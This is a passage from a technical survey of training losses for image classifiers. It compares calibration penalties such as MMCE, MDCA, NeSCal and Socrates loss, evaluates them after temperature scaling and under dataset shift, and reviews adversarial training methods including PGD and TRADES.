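This soft uncertainty is 0.5 at h = κ and rises with h. The penalty doesn't strictly measure calibration, because for a group of similar inputs that the network gets right 70% of the time, the penalty is lower if the network is certain than if its confidence is 0.7.

The table shows results for a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, averaged over ten runs. ECE here is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which makes it higher than ordinary ECE on the same bins.

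| Loss | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 78.7% | 0.091 | 0.054 |
| Cross-entropy + MMCE | 77.2% | 0.048 | 0.041 |
| Focal | 78.3% | 0.047 | 0.065 |
| Focal + soft bins | 78.6% | 0.023 | 0.052 |
| Focal + soft AvUC | 78.1% | 0.016 | 0.042 |

Training with either soft penalty gave a lower ECE than cross-entropy with temperature scaling, except on ImageNet, where the ECE was 0.023 for cross-entropy plus soft AvUC and 0.022 for cross-entropy plus temperature scaling.

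### Matching class frequencies

Hebbalaguppe, Prakash and colleagues (2022), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, dropped both bins and kernels. Their penalty, MDCA, compares the average probability of each class in a batch with the frequency of that class:

MDCA = (1/K) Σ_k |average of p_k − frequency of class k|

MDCA is easy to differentiate and covers all K classes, but errors can easily cancel. For example, if a batch has 50 examples from each of two classes, and the network is right on 45 of each with a confidence of 0.99 on every example, the average probability of each class is 0.5. This matches the class's frequency in the batch, so MDCA is zero even though the network is overconfident by 0.09.

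Cross-entropy already matches the average predicted probability of each class to the class's frequency in the training set when the final layer's biases are trained to a minimum, because the gradient for the bias on class k is the average predicted probability minus the class frequency. Focal loss lacks this property, which may be why MDCA worked best in combination with it. That combination gave an ECE of 0.007 on CIFAR-100, against 0.019 for the best earlier method, although calibration error across all classes fell by only about 6%.

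Later results were less impressive. In *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and measured an ECE of 0.060 with cross-entropy, 0.057 with focal loss and MDCA combined, and 0.087 with MMCE.

### Satisfying the penalty without calibrating the network

All these penalties use training examples, nearly all of which a large network can classify correctly. If every answer in a batch is right and has confidence c, MMCE equals 1 − c. The penalty then pushes confidence towards 1, just as cross-entropy does, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it can't prevent overfitting in this case. In the earlier two-class example, at a logit gap of 5, MMCE on the training set would be only 0.007, while confidence on the test set exceeds accuracy by 0.093. Karandikar and colleagues report that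 their soft penalties can still lower test ECE after the network has memorised its training set, but only with a modified procedure they call interleaved training.

Selecting the penalty strength λ by ECE on held-out data can favour penalties so strong that they remove useful differences between predictions, because a network that gives every input the same confidence can have an ECE of zero. For this reason, Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, selected settings by validation NLL, accepting that the chosen network might have a higher ECE. Many penalties also add settings of their own, as *ESD* (2023) notes, so the choice of selection criterion matters more.

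### Making neighbouring predictions agree

Horowitz and Gal's own method, NeSCal, penalises disagreement between similar examples instead of estimating calibration error. The network first trains with cross-entropy alone. After this warm-up, the method links each training example to the ten others with the most similar internal representations, and it keeps these links fixed. The loss then becomes

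loss = cross-entropy + λ · average of JS(p_i, p_j) over linked pairs

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from each of the two predictions to their midpoint. It is zero when the predictions are identical. The strength λ decreases over the rest of training.

To see when this could help, take two neighbours with the same predicted class. Let a be the true chance that each prediction is right, c its confidence and e = c − a its error. Suppose smoothing replaces both confidences with their average. The sum of the two squared errors is

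before: ½(e_i + e_j)² + ½(e_i − e_j)²

after: ½(e_i + e_j)² + ½(a_i − a_j)²

Averaging therefore helps on average when

(a_i − a_j)² < E[(e_i − e_j)²]

where the expectation is over random training runs. The neighbours' errors must differ by more than their true chances of being right.

Averaging two neighbours' confidences leaves the term ½(e_i + e_j)² unchanged, so it cannot remove an error that both share. Suppose the true chances are 0.80 and 0.84. If the confidences are 0.95 and 0.79, averaging them to 0.87 lowers the sum of squared errors from 0.025 to 0.006. If both predictions are overconfident by 0.10, averaging raises the sum slightly, from 0.020 to 0.021. Overconfidence across the whole network is this kind of shared error, and temperature scaling is well suited to correcting it.

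NeSCal lowered test NLL relative to cross-entropy on all 11 main benchmarks, by 9% to 12% on the CIFAR datasets, 4% on Tiny-ImageNet and about 1% or less on text and tabular data. Horowitz and Gal found that the gains persisted after temperature scaling. Linking random examples gave a higher NLL in all three of their tests, so the choice of neighbours matters. On Tiny-ImageNet, only 54% of linked pairs had the same predicted class when smoothing began, which increases the risk of blurring real differences. On some of the tabular and text datasets, neighbours already agreed so closely that there was little to smooth.

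### A slower final layer

Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, leave the loss alone and change the speed at which one part of the network learns. They treat the final layer as a built-in recalibration step for the rest of the network. Both parts use the same batch and the same cross-entropy gradient, but with different learning rates:

final layer: w ← w − η_c · gradient

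all other layers: w ← w − η_f · gradient, with η_c < η_f

The idea comes from two-level optimisation, in which the recalibration step should take into account how the rest of the network will respond. Updating the final layer more slowly gives the other layers time to adapt to each change. The method needs no held-out calibration data and adds only one setting. But the loss still falls as the logits grow, so any improvement must come from the path training takes.

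On CIFAR-100, a 101-layer ResNet trained this way had an NLL of 1.08, compared with 2.98 for ordinary training and 1.78 after temperature scaling. Accuracy rose from 65.0% to 70.5%. But the baseline was weak, since the much smaller ResNet-18 in Berta and colleagues' experiments reached an NLL of about 1.0 on the same dataset with ordinary training and temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10, the slower final layer only matched temperature scaling (both had an NLL of 0.38), and it reduced accuracy on corrupted images from 74.3% to 68.8%.

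### An "unknown" class

Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Socrates Loss*, give the network an extra output for "unknown". No training example has this label, but the loss can reward the network for putting probability there:

loss = −(1 − p_y)^γ [t log p_y + β(1 − t) log p_u]

Here p_y is the probability of the correct class and p_u that of the unknown class. The factor (1 − p_y)^γ comes from focal loss. The target t starts at 1, and after each epoch it moves towards the network's own prediction:

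new t = α · old t + (1 − α) · p_y

An example that stays difficult for the network therefore gets a lower target, which leaves more weight for the unknown class. The multiplier β is the largest probability of any wrong class minus p_u, with a minimum of zero. If a wrong class has probability 0.3 and the unknown class 0.1, β is 0.2 and the loss pushes probability towards the unknown class. Once the unknown class has more probability than every wrong class, β is zero and only focal loss, scaled by t, remains.

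With VGG-16, an older convolutional network, Socrates loss had an ECE of 0.035 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.075 for focal loss, at a similar accuracy (71.3% against 71.9%). With a 110-layer ResNet, the ECEs were 0.029 and 0.065. The comparison probably favors Socrates loss somewhat, because Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues tuned its settings for these experiments but took most of the other methods' settings from earlier papers. Socrates loss did less well on SVHN, where its ECE was 0.025, compared with 0.013 for the Brier score. When the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained Vision Transformer on CIFAR-100, Socrates loss left it underconfident, with an ECE of 0.053. A method based on contrastive learning had an ECE of 0.006 and slightly higher accuracy.

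## What remains after recalibration and under distribution shift

Most of the calibration gains described so far were measured on networks that had not been recalibrated. The fair baseline for a calibration loss is cross-entropy plus one fitted temperature, and label smoothing gave worse calibration than this baseline in all three tasks that Müller and colleagues tested.

### Calibrated but less calibratable

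In *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Wang, Feng and Zhang compared this baseline with label smoothing, focal loss and a penalty on the sum of the absolute logits. They trained a 32-layer ResNet on three image datasets and a small convolutional network on newsgroup posts, with five runs per setting. The table gives ECE before and after temperature scaling.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Logit penalty | Focal loss |
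|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.030 → 0.007 | 0.018 → 0.014 | 0.019 → 0.012 | 0.010 → 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.064 → 0.010 | 0.027 → 0.025 | 0.029 → 0.027 | 0.030 → 0.014 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.195 → 0.014 | 0.023 → 0.014 | 0.081 → 0.039 | 0.023 → 0.021 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.208 → 0.031 | 0.059 → 0.052 | 0.133 → 0.027 | 0.038 → 0.038 |

Cross-entropy had the highest ECE on every dataset before scaling. After scaling, it had the lowest on SVHN and CIFAR-10, was level with label smoothing on CIFAR-100, and had the second lowest on the newsgroup posts. Wang and colleagues call a network calibratable if recalibration can make its calibration error low. In their terms, the other losses made networks less calibratable, even though those networks were better calibrated before scaling.

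The fitted temperatures help explain this. On CIFAR-10, the best temperature was 2.51 for cross-entropy and 0.96 for label smoothing. The smoothed network's average confidence already matched its accuracy, so a temperature could correct little overall error. But it was still overconfident on its least certain predictions, and a single temperature can't lower confidence on those without lowering it on all the others too.

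Wang and colleagues think the deeper cause is a loss of information about which examples are hard. For each training example, they recorded the epoch after which the network never misclassified it, and treated late-learned examples as hard. Under cross-entropy, the largest logits covered a wide range and differed between easy and hard examples. Label smoothing and the logit penalty squeezed them into a narrow range with little difference between the two groups. They conjecture that a network fits the easy examples first, and that while it learns the hard ones, the penalty holds down its confidence on the easy ones until the groups look alike. The timing of the change on CIFAR-10 is consistent with this. Under label smoothing, the lowest ECE that any temperature could achieve began to rise around epoch 10, and stronger smoothing made it rise earlier and further.

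ECE is a poor test of this idea, though, because it doesn't measure how well confidence separates easy examples from hard ones. Wang and colleagues also recalibrated with histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of the validation examples in the same bin. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the smoothed network's ECE to 0.009, close to the cross-entropy network's 0.007. A more flexible correction could therefore remove most of the gap that remained after temperature scaling, whether or not the smoothed network had also lost information.

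The tuning also matters, because Wang and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by the model's ECE on the test data before recalibration. That favours strong penalties, and some were strong enough to reduce accuracy. On the newsgroup posts, focal loss cut accuracy from 72.9% to 59.2%.

### Inverse focal loss

If holding confidence down makes a network less calibratable, pushing it up might do the opposite. Wang and colleagues tested this with inverse focal loss, which gives extra weight to examples the network already classifies confidently:

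loss = −(1 + p)^γ log p

Here p is again the probability of the correct class. Dividing the derivative by that of cross-entropy gives

(1 + p)^γ + γp(1 + p)^(γ−1) log p

At γ = 3, this ratio is 0.5 when p is 0.1, about 1 when p is 0.5, and 5.8 when p is 0.9. Like focal loss, the loss is improper, but it favours overconfident predictions, whereas focal loss favours underconfident ones. In a two-class problem where one class has a true probability of 0.8, the prediction that minimises the expected loss is 0.89 at γ = 1 and 0.97 at γ = 3. Ordinary focal loss gives 0.69 and 0.59.

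As expected, inverse focal loss made networks more overconfident, so they needed higher temperatures. After temperature scaling, it had a lower ECE than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with similar accuracy. But plain cross-entropy did well on SVHN, and ordinary focal loss at γ = 1 was best on the newsgroup posts. Histogram binning reversed the result on CIFAR-10 and left no clear trend with γ. A worse raw ECE can therefore go with a better recalibrated one, but these results give no general reason to prefer overconfident networks.

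### Tuning every loss the same way

Horowitz and Gal ran a more even comparison when they tested NeSCal, their penalty on disagreement between similar examples, against cross-entropy and six other objectives. They chose the settings and stopping epoch for all eight by validation NLL. The table gives test NLL before and after temperature scaling for three of the eight.

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Label smoothing |
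|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.207 → 0.186 | 0.182 → 0.181 | 0.229 → 0.219 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.1972 → 0.1575 | 0.1572 → 0.1568 | 0.184 → 0.183 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.878 → 0.849 | 0.846 → 0.845 | 0.897 → 0.895 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.879 → 0.807 | 0.768 → 0.768 | 0.839 → 0.837 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.470 → 1.442 | 1.496 → 1.495 | 1.482 → 1.456 |

With a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, scaling with a single temperature removed almost all of focal loss's lead over cross-entropy, leaving a difference of 0.0007, less than a tenth of the standard deviation between runs. With the same network on CIFAR-100, the lead shrank from 0.110 to 0.039, which is still several times the standard deviation. On Tiny-ImageNet, focal loss was worse than cross-entropy both before and after scaling. It was also worse on all three tabular datasets, with an NLL 1% to 18% higher after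 scaling.

After scaling, label smoothing and MMCE, the penalty that compares predictions in pairs, both did worse than cross-entropy in all five image settings. But label smoothing did much better than cross-entropy on the newsgroup posts, with a scaled NLL of 0.636 compared with 0.731. NeSCal had the lowest scaled NLL in seven of the eight image and tabular settings. With a ResNet-50 on the two CIFAR datasets, its scaled NLL was about 6% lower than that of the next-best method. It also raised accuracy in seven of the eight settings, so its advantage is more than a change in average confidence. Other groups have yet to repeat the comparison.

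Focal loss does better in these results than in Wang and colleagues', and the choice of metric is one likely reason. Unlike ECE, NLL improves when a network separates the classes better, and the two metrics can move in opposite directions. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, trained a small network to choose a separate temperature for each input to an ImageNet classifier. When they trained it to minimise NLL, ECE began to rise after epoch 30. By epoch 80, ECE had risen by 8%, while NLL had fallen by a further 15%.

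Tuning may also affect how the losses compare after recalibration. The focal loss strengths that Wang and colleagues chose by ECE lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.3 on CIFAR-100. Selecting by NLL would have penalised this drop. Horowitz and Gal's stopping rule may have put cross-entropy at a disadvantage, because unscaled NLL tends to stop an overconfident network too early. Berta and colleagues chose the epoch after scaling instead, which gave a 3% improvement on CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet and is less necessary with focal loss. The stopping rule could account for much of the 5% lead that focal loss kept on CIFAR-100, but nobody has tested this directly.

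The results also depend on architecture. In Horowitz and Gal's experiments, focal loss kept a large lead on CIFAR-100 with the WideResNet and almost none with the ResNet-50.

### Raw ECE as a guide to recalibrated ECE

On the CIFAR datasets, ECE varied across Horowitz and Gal's eight methods by 0.022 to 0.063 before temperature scaling, depending on the setting, and by 0.005 to 0.011 afterwards. Differences this small make it hard to rank the methods, and the ranking from before scaling may not hold.

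In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks that are better calibrated before temperature scaling are also better calibrated after it. They had 117,702 trained networks, covering 39,234 architectures on each of three image datasets. For 6,466 of the architectures, they ranked the CIFAR-10 networks by ECE before and after scaling and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was nearly zero, and they saw the same pattern on the other two datasets.

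This collection varies the architecture, not the loss, so it bears only indirectly on the choice of training objective. Noise probably also lowers the correlation, because chance makes up a larger share of ECE once scaling has removed most of the real error. Tao and colleagues found signs of this when they changed the number of bins. Increasing it to 100 roughly doubled ECE after scaling, increasing it to 500 multiplied ECE by five, and the rankings at 100 and 500 bins were almost unrelated. ECE before scaling was much less sensitive. Comparisons of losses after recalibration therefore need several bin counts or a measure that doesn't use bins.

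More flexible recalibration narrows the differences between losses further. Guo, Tao and colleagues use a 49-parameter network to compute a separate temperature for each input from the gap between its two largest logits. They fit this network on validation data by minimising a smooth version of ECE. The table shows the effect on ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-100 with six losses.

| Training loss | ECE, no recalibration | ECE, one temperature per input |
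|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.175 | 0.010 |
| MMCE | 0.153 | 0.009 |
| Label smoothing | 0.078 | 0.015 |
| Brier score | 0.065 | 0.010 |
| Focal, γ = 3 | 0.052 | 0.006 |
| Focal, schedule | 0.045 | 0.013 |

Across four networks and both CIFAR datasets, every loss ended with an ECE below 0.02. A method that minimises something close to ECE ought to do well on ECE, so this result is weak evidence about the overall quality of the probabilities. But it means that a low ECE alone is hardly a reason to change the training loss.

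### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Recalibration cannot easily restore the difference in confidence between correct and incorrect predictions once a network has lost it. In *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and Its Impact on Refinement*, Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021) measured this difference with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, as a proxy for refinement. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 are newly collected test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

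| Test set and network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Entropy penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.938 | 0.735 | 0.936 | 0.924 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.909 | 0.760 | 0.883 | 0.845 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.857 | 0.820 | 0.854 | 0.859 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.868 | 0.851 | 0.864 | 0.852 |
| CIFAR-10.1, VGG-16 | 0.862 | 0.774 | 0.843 | 0.806 |
| ImageNetV2, ResNet-50 | 0.850 | 0.837 | 0.853 | 0.831 |

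Label smoothing did by far the most damage on CIFAR-10. Focal loss did less damage, and its effect depended heavily on the network. The entropy penalty did almost no damage in most settings, but it also improved calibration least on the CIFAR datasets. These results support Wang and colleagues' idea about lost information more directly than their own ECE figures do, at least for label smoothing.

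The effect looks small on ImageNet. Singh and colleagues suspect this is because their ImageNet network overfitted far less, with a training accuracy of about 78% compared with over 99% on the CIFAR datasets. AUROC may also understate the harm, because it averages over all thresholds, while the failures Xia and colleagues found on ImageNet were among the most confident predictions. Logit normalisation can undo much of this harm.

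Singh and colleagues add a formula in which a higher AUROC lowers ECE, but the derivation doesn't hold. It equates the network's accuracy with the average accuracy of a second classifier, which uses a confidence threshold to guess which of the network's predictions are right. For a network with 95% accuracy, the formula for that average gives at most 55%. Their measurements don't depend on this derivation.

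### When the data shift

A temperature fitted on familiar data can be wrong for shifted data, because accuracy usually falls further than confidence. Suppose a network classifies 90% of familiar images and 75% of shifted ones correctly, with the same average confidence on both. If that confidence is 0.90, the network is well calibrated on familiar images and overconfident by 0.15 on shifted ones. If a training loss lowers the average confidence to 0.80, the network is underconfident by 0.10 on familiar images and overconfident by 0.05 on shifted ones.

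In Singh and colleagues' ImageNet results, label smoothing raised ECE from 0.034 to 0.059 on the original test set but reduced it from 0.081 to 0.036 on ImageNetV2, where accuracy was about 13 points lower.

The broadest evidence comes from Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner, tissue slides with a different stain and wildlife photographs from new locations. Each model used one of five losses: cross-entropy, label smoothing, an entropy penalty, focal loss, or smoothing and the entropy penalty together. They kept the strengths of smoothing and the entropy penalty the same for every task, reasoning that nobody can tune a loss on a shift that hasn't happened yet.

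Among networks trained from scratch and not recalibrated, the combination of label smoothing and the entropy penalty had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On two tasks with photographs of animals and objects, its ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Neither smoothing nor the entropy penalty was as consistent alone. Accuracy hardly differed between the losses, so the gain probably came from lower confidence, which often made calibration worse on unshifted data.

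After recalibration, no loss consistently beat cross-entropy on familiar or shifted data. The choice of calibration data had a larger effect. Roschewitz and colleagues enlarged the validation set by about 10% with photographs of textures unrelated to any of the tasks. For single networks, this improved calibration under shift whichever training loss was used, and plain temperature scaling with these images did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifted data. The unrelated images probably work by lowering confidence, since none of the network's classes is correct for them. As with the combined loss, calibration on familiar data sometimes got worse.

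Pretraining and ensembling helped more reliably than any change to the loss. Networks fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data) were much better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, and a check on model size indicated that pretraining was responsible. Averaging the predictions of three networks improved calibration further. For these ensembles, the texture images often worsened calibration, perhaps because averaging networks that disagree already lowers confidence. Applying ordinary temperature scaling to each network before averaging worked best.

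### Features for new tasks

Changing the loss can also affect how useful a network's features are for other tasks, and no adjustment to the network's probabilities will reveal this. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* compares nine training objectives, with eight ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet for each. It scores how similarly pairs of networks represent the same images at each layer. The first two thirds of the layers were very similar regardless of the loss, and consistent differences appeared only in the last third.

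In the layer just before the output, the losses differed mainly in how tightly they clustered each class. The paper measures this as

class separation = 1 − (average distance within classes / average distance overall)

where distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. The table compares five of the objectives. Cosine softmax computes each logit from the angle between the features and the class's weights. For the linear classifiers, the researchers froze the ImageNet features and trained only a new output layer. The last column is an average over eight datasets after fine-tuning the whole network.

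| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Linear classifier, cars | Linear classifier, food | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.35 | 60.3% | 74.6% | 86.2% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.42 | 54.8% | 72.7% | 86.3% |
| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 0.60 | 48.3% | 68.1% | 86.2% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 36.7% | 62.0% | 85.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 15.3% | 39.8% | 85.6% |

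Across the nine objectives, the rank correlation between class separation and average linear transfer accuracy was −0.93. Since the losses differ in other ways too, the researchers also varied class separation within a single loss, cosine softmax, by changing its training temperature. Raising the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6% but increased separation from 0.56 to 0.77, and accuracy on cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. Tight clusters discard differences between images of the same class that a new task may depend on.

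Fine-tuning the whole network removed most of the gap, presumably because it changes the last layers most, and those are the layers that the choice of loss affects. Tight clusters can even help if the new task has the same classes. When the researchers relearned the ImageNet output layer from 40,000 images, features with greater separation gave higher accuracy. Somewhat greater separation helped on only one transfer dataset, a set of cat and dog breeds that shares 25 of its 37 classes with ImageNet. On shifted versions of ImageNet, where the classes stay the same, the choice of loss affected accuracy much less than it did in linear transfer.

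## Adversarial training objectives

The losses described so far are computed only at the training inputs, so they do not directly protect a network against adversarial examples. Adversarial training still uses cross-entropy, but computes it at the highest-loss input that an attack can find near each training input.

The method has its standard form from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. If S is the set of allowed changes and θ stands for the network's weights, the objective is

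min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. When the limit is ε per pixel value, the attack starts from a random point within the limit and repeats the PGD step

x' ← Π(x' + α · sign(∇ℓ))

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Each attack step changes every pixel value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and Π moves the result back inside the limit. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255. The network then takes one ordinary training step on the altered images with their original labels. Each of the seven attack steps needs its own forward and backward pass, so training takes about eight times as much computation as usual.

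Danskin's theorem gives a reason to expect this procedure to lower the worst-case loss, even though the worst input changes with the weights. It shows that for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst input gives a direction that lowers that loss. Deep networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the training loss on attacked inputs still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different inputs but at similar loss values, so Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. AutoAttack later lowered the published robust accuracy of nearly every network that Croce and Hein tested, so its results only partly support this conjecture.

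### A linear classifier under attack

For a linear classifier, the inner maximisation has an exact solution. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and let the margin be m = y(w·x + b). An attacker who can change each coordinate by at most ε does the most damage by shifting coordinate i by ε in the direction that lowers the margin, which costs the classifier ε|w_i|. The total loss of margin is

ε Σ_i |w_i|

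A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, usually scaled from 0 to 1. If the weight on each value has a magnitude of 0.05, an attack that changes each value by 8/255 lowers the margin by 4.8. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and would typically move the margin by only 0.09. This is why a network that tolerates visible noise can still fail on an imperceptible attack.

The worst-case cross-entropy is then

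log(1 + exp(−m + ε Σ_i |w_i|))

For a linear classifier, adversarial training with each input changed by up to ε resembles adding a penalty on the sum of absolute weights, except that the penalty's effect fades once the margin under attack is large. A training step moves w_i in proportion to y·x_i − ε·sign(w_i), so a weight shrinks towards zero unless its input favours the correct class by more than ε on average. For a deep network, the absolute input gradients take the place of the absolute weights when ε is small, and some methods that need less computation penalise those gradients instead of running an attack.

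### The first results

Mądry and colleagues trained a widened ResNet on CIFAR-10, which reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. On MNIST, with a much larger perturbation limit of 0.3, a small adversarially trained convolutional network reached 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under a PGD attack.

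Adversarial training needed a strong inner attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε, and networks trained against it with large ε learned to resist that step but not PGD. The network also had to be large enough. The smallest networks learned the clean task easily, but when trained against PGD they predicted the same class for every input. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the decision boundary, which must be more complicated to keep a whole box around every training point on the correct side than to separate only the points.

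### TRADES

Plain adversarial training never shows the network a clean image, so it has no direct way to trade clean accuracy against robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from an exact split:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unmodified inputs that the network misclassifies. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that an allowed change can move across the decision boundary.

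The natural error and the boundary error both count mistakes, which gradient descent can't minimise directly, so Zhang and colleagues bound each with a smooth loss. In a two-class problem where the sign of a score f gives the predicted class, the product f(x)·f(x') is negative exactly when the attacked input x' gets a different class from x. A decreasing function φ with φ(0) ≥ 1 is at least 1 whenever this product is negative. Taking the largest value of φ(f(x)·f(x')) over the allowed attacks on each input, then averaging over inputs, therefore gives an upper bound on the boundary error. An ordinary classification loss controls the natural error. When the task was to tell 1s from 3s in MNIST, the combined bound was within 0.007 of the quantity it bounds.

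With more classes, the method is a heuristic extension of this argument. The loss, called TRADES, is usually written as

loss = CE(label, p(x)) + β · max over x' of KL(p(x)‖p(x'))

where p(x) is the prediction on the clean image and β is usually 6. The second term makes no use of the label, so unlabelled images can contribute to it. The inner search has to start from a slightly perturbed copy of the image, because at x itself the divergence is zero and so is its gradient.

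The gradient of the divergence with respect to the attacked image's logits is p(x') − p(x). This is the cross-entropy gradient with the clean prediction in place of the label, so TRADES uses the network's own predictions as soft labels for attacked images. The divergence also has a gradient with respect to the clean image's logits. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.4 after the attack. Cross-entropy contributes −0.1 to the gradient on the clean image's correct logit, and the divergence, weighted by β = 6, contributes 1.41. The training step therefore lowers the network's confidence in the correct class on the clean image while raising it on the attacked one, which also affects calibration.

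Zhang and colleagues compared TRADES with Mądry and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10, using a 20-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 0.031. This table shows the two kinds of error for each method, calculated from its accuracies.

| Method | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 12.7% | 40.3% | 53.0% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 11.4% | 39.5% | 50.9% |
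| TRADES, β = 6 | 15.1% | 28.3% | 43.4% |

Increasing β to 6 cut boundary error by more than a quarter and raised natural error by less than four points. These results predate AutoAttack, so the true boundary errors are probably higher. However, running PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 20 raised the robust error at β = 6 by only 0.2 points.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Zhang and colleagues traced the trade-off by varying the coefficient β, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional network on MNIST, where the perturbation limit was 0.1.

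| β | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.4% | 91.1% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy worsens as the weight on the robustness term increases. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of accuracy under attack and loses 4 points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds only 1 point and loses 2. On MNIST, clean accuracy barely falls.

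Researchers disagree about why adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean inputs. One view, which *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) attributes to Tsipras and colleagues, is that robustness and accuracy can be fundamentally at odds. Suppose each of 3,072 input features averages +0.01 for one class and −0.01 for the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. Each feature is nearly useless alone, but their sum identifies the class almost perfectly. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 8/255 can shift the averages of both classes to zero, after which no classifier does better than chance. A network that must withstand this attack can't rely on these weak features, so its clean accuracy falls.

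Zhang and colleagues give a starker example, in which the true class alternates along a line in segments of length ε. The perfect classifier has a natural error of zero and a robust error of 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 50% on both measures, which is the best possible robust error. But in this example the attack changes the true class of the input, whereas a change of 8/255 to a photograph doesn't alter what a person sees in it. People classify most such images correctly either way, so the task seems to allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

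The rival view is that the drop in accuracy comes from limited data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* proves that in linear regression without noise, robust self-training, in which a model also learns from its own labels for extra data, eliminates the trade-off. The paper also cites theoretical work in which the drop disappears with unlimited data if perturbations are small. Mądry and colleagues' results suggest that limited network size is a third cause. These explanations are compatible, and the linear proof doesn't show how much of the drop on real images more data would remove.

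### Robust overfitting

Overfitting does more harm in adversarial training than in ordinary training, where test accuracy can keep improving long after the network has begun to overfit, as it did for Guo and colleagues' ResNet. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reports that after a certain point, further adversarial training keeps lowering the loss on attacked training inputs but raises it on attacked test inputs. The effect is closely tied to the learning rate schedule.

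"Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning" shows that robust test error can rise late in adversarial training, and that keeping an earlier version of the network avoids this increase. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 limit of 128/255, this cut robust test error from 31.1% to 28.4%. More importantly, the paper found that plain adversarial training with early stopping matched the best methods of the time. Some of the reported progress from new losses may therefore have come from when each network stopped training. A fair comparison has to choose the stopping point for every loss in the same way, using robust error on held-out data.

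Training with single-step attacks is attractive because it takes much less computation, but it can fail in a different way, called catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero within a few epochs, while accuracy under FGSM rises and can exceed clean accuracy. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found in *SORA* that such a network resists FGSM at some step sizes and fails at others, including some much smaller than the perturbation limit used in training. They attribute this to the fixed size of the training attack, since the network needs to lower its loss only at the few points that the attack reaches.

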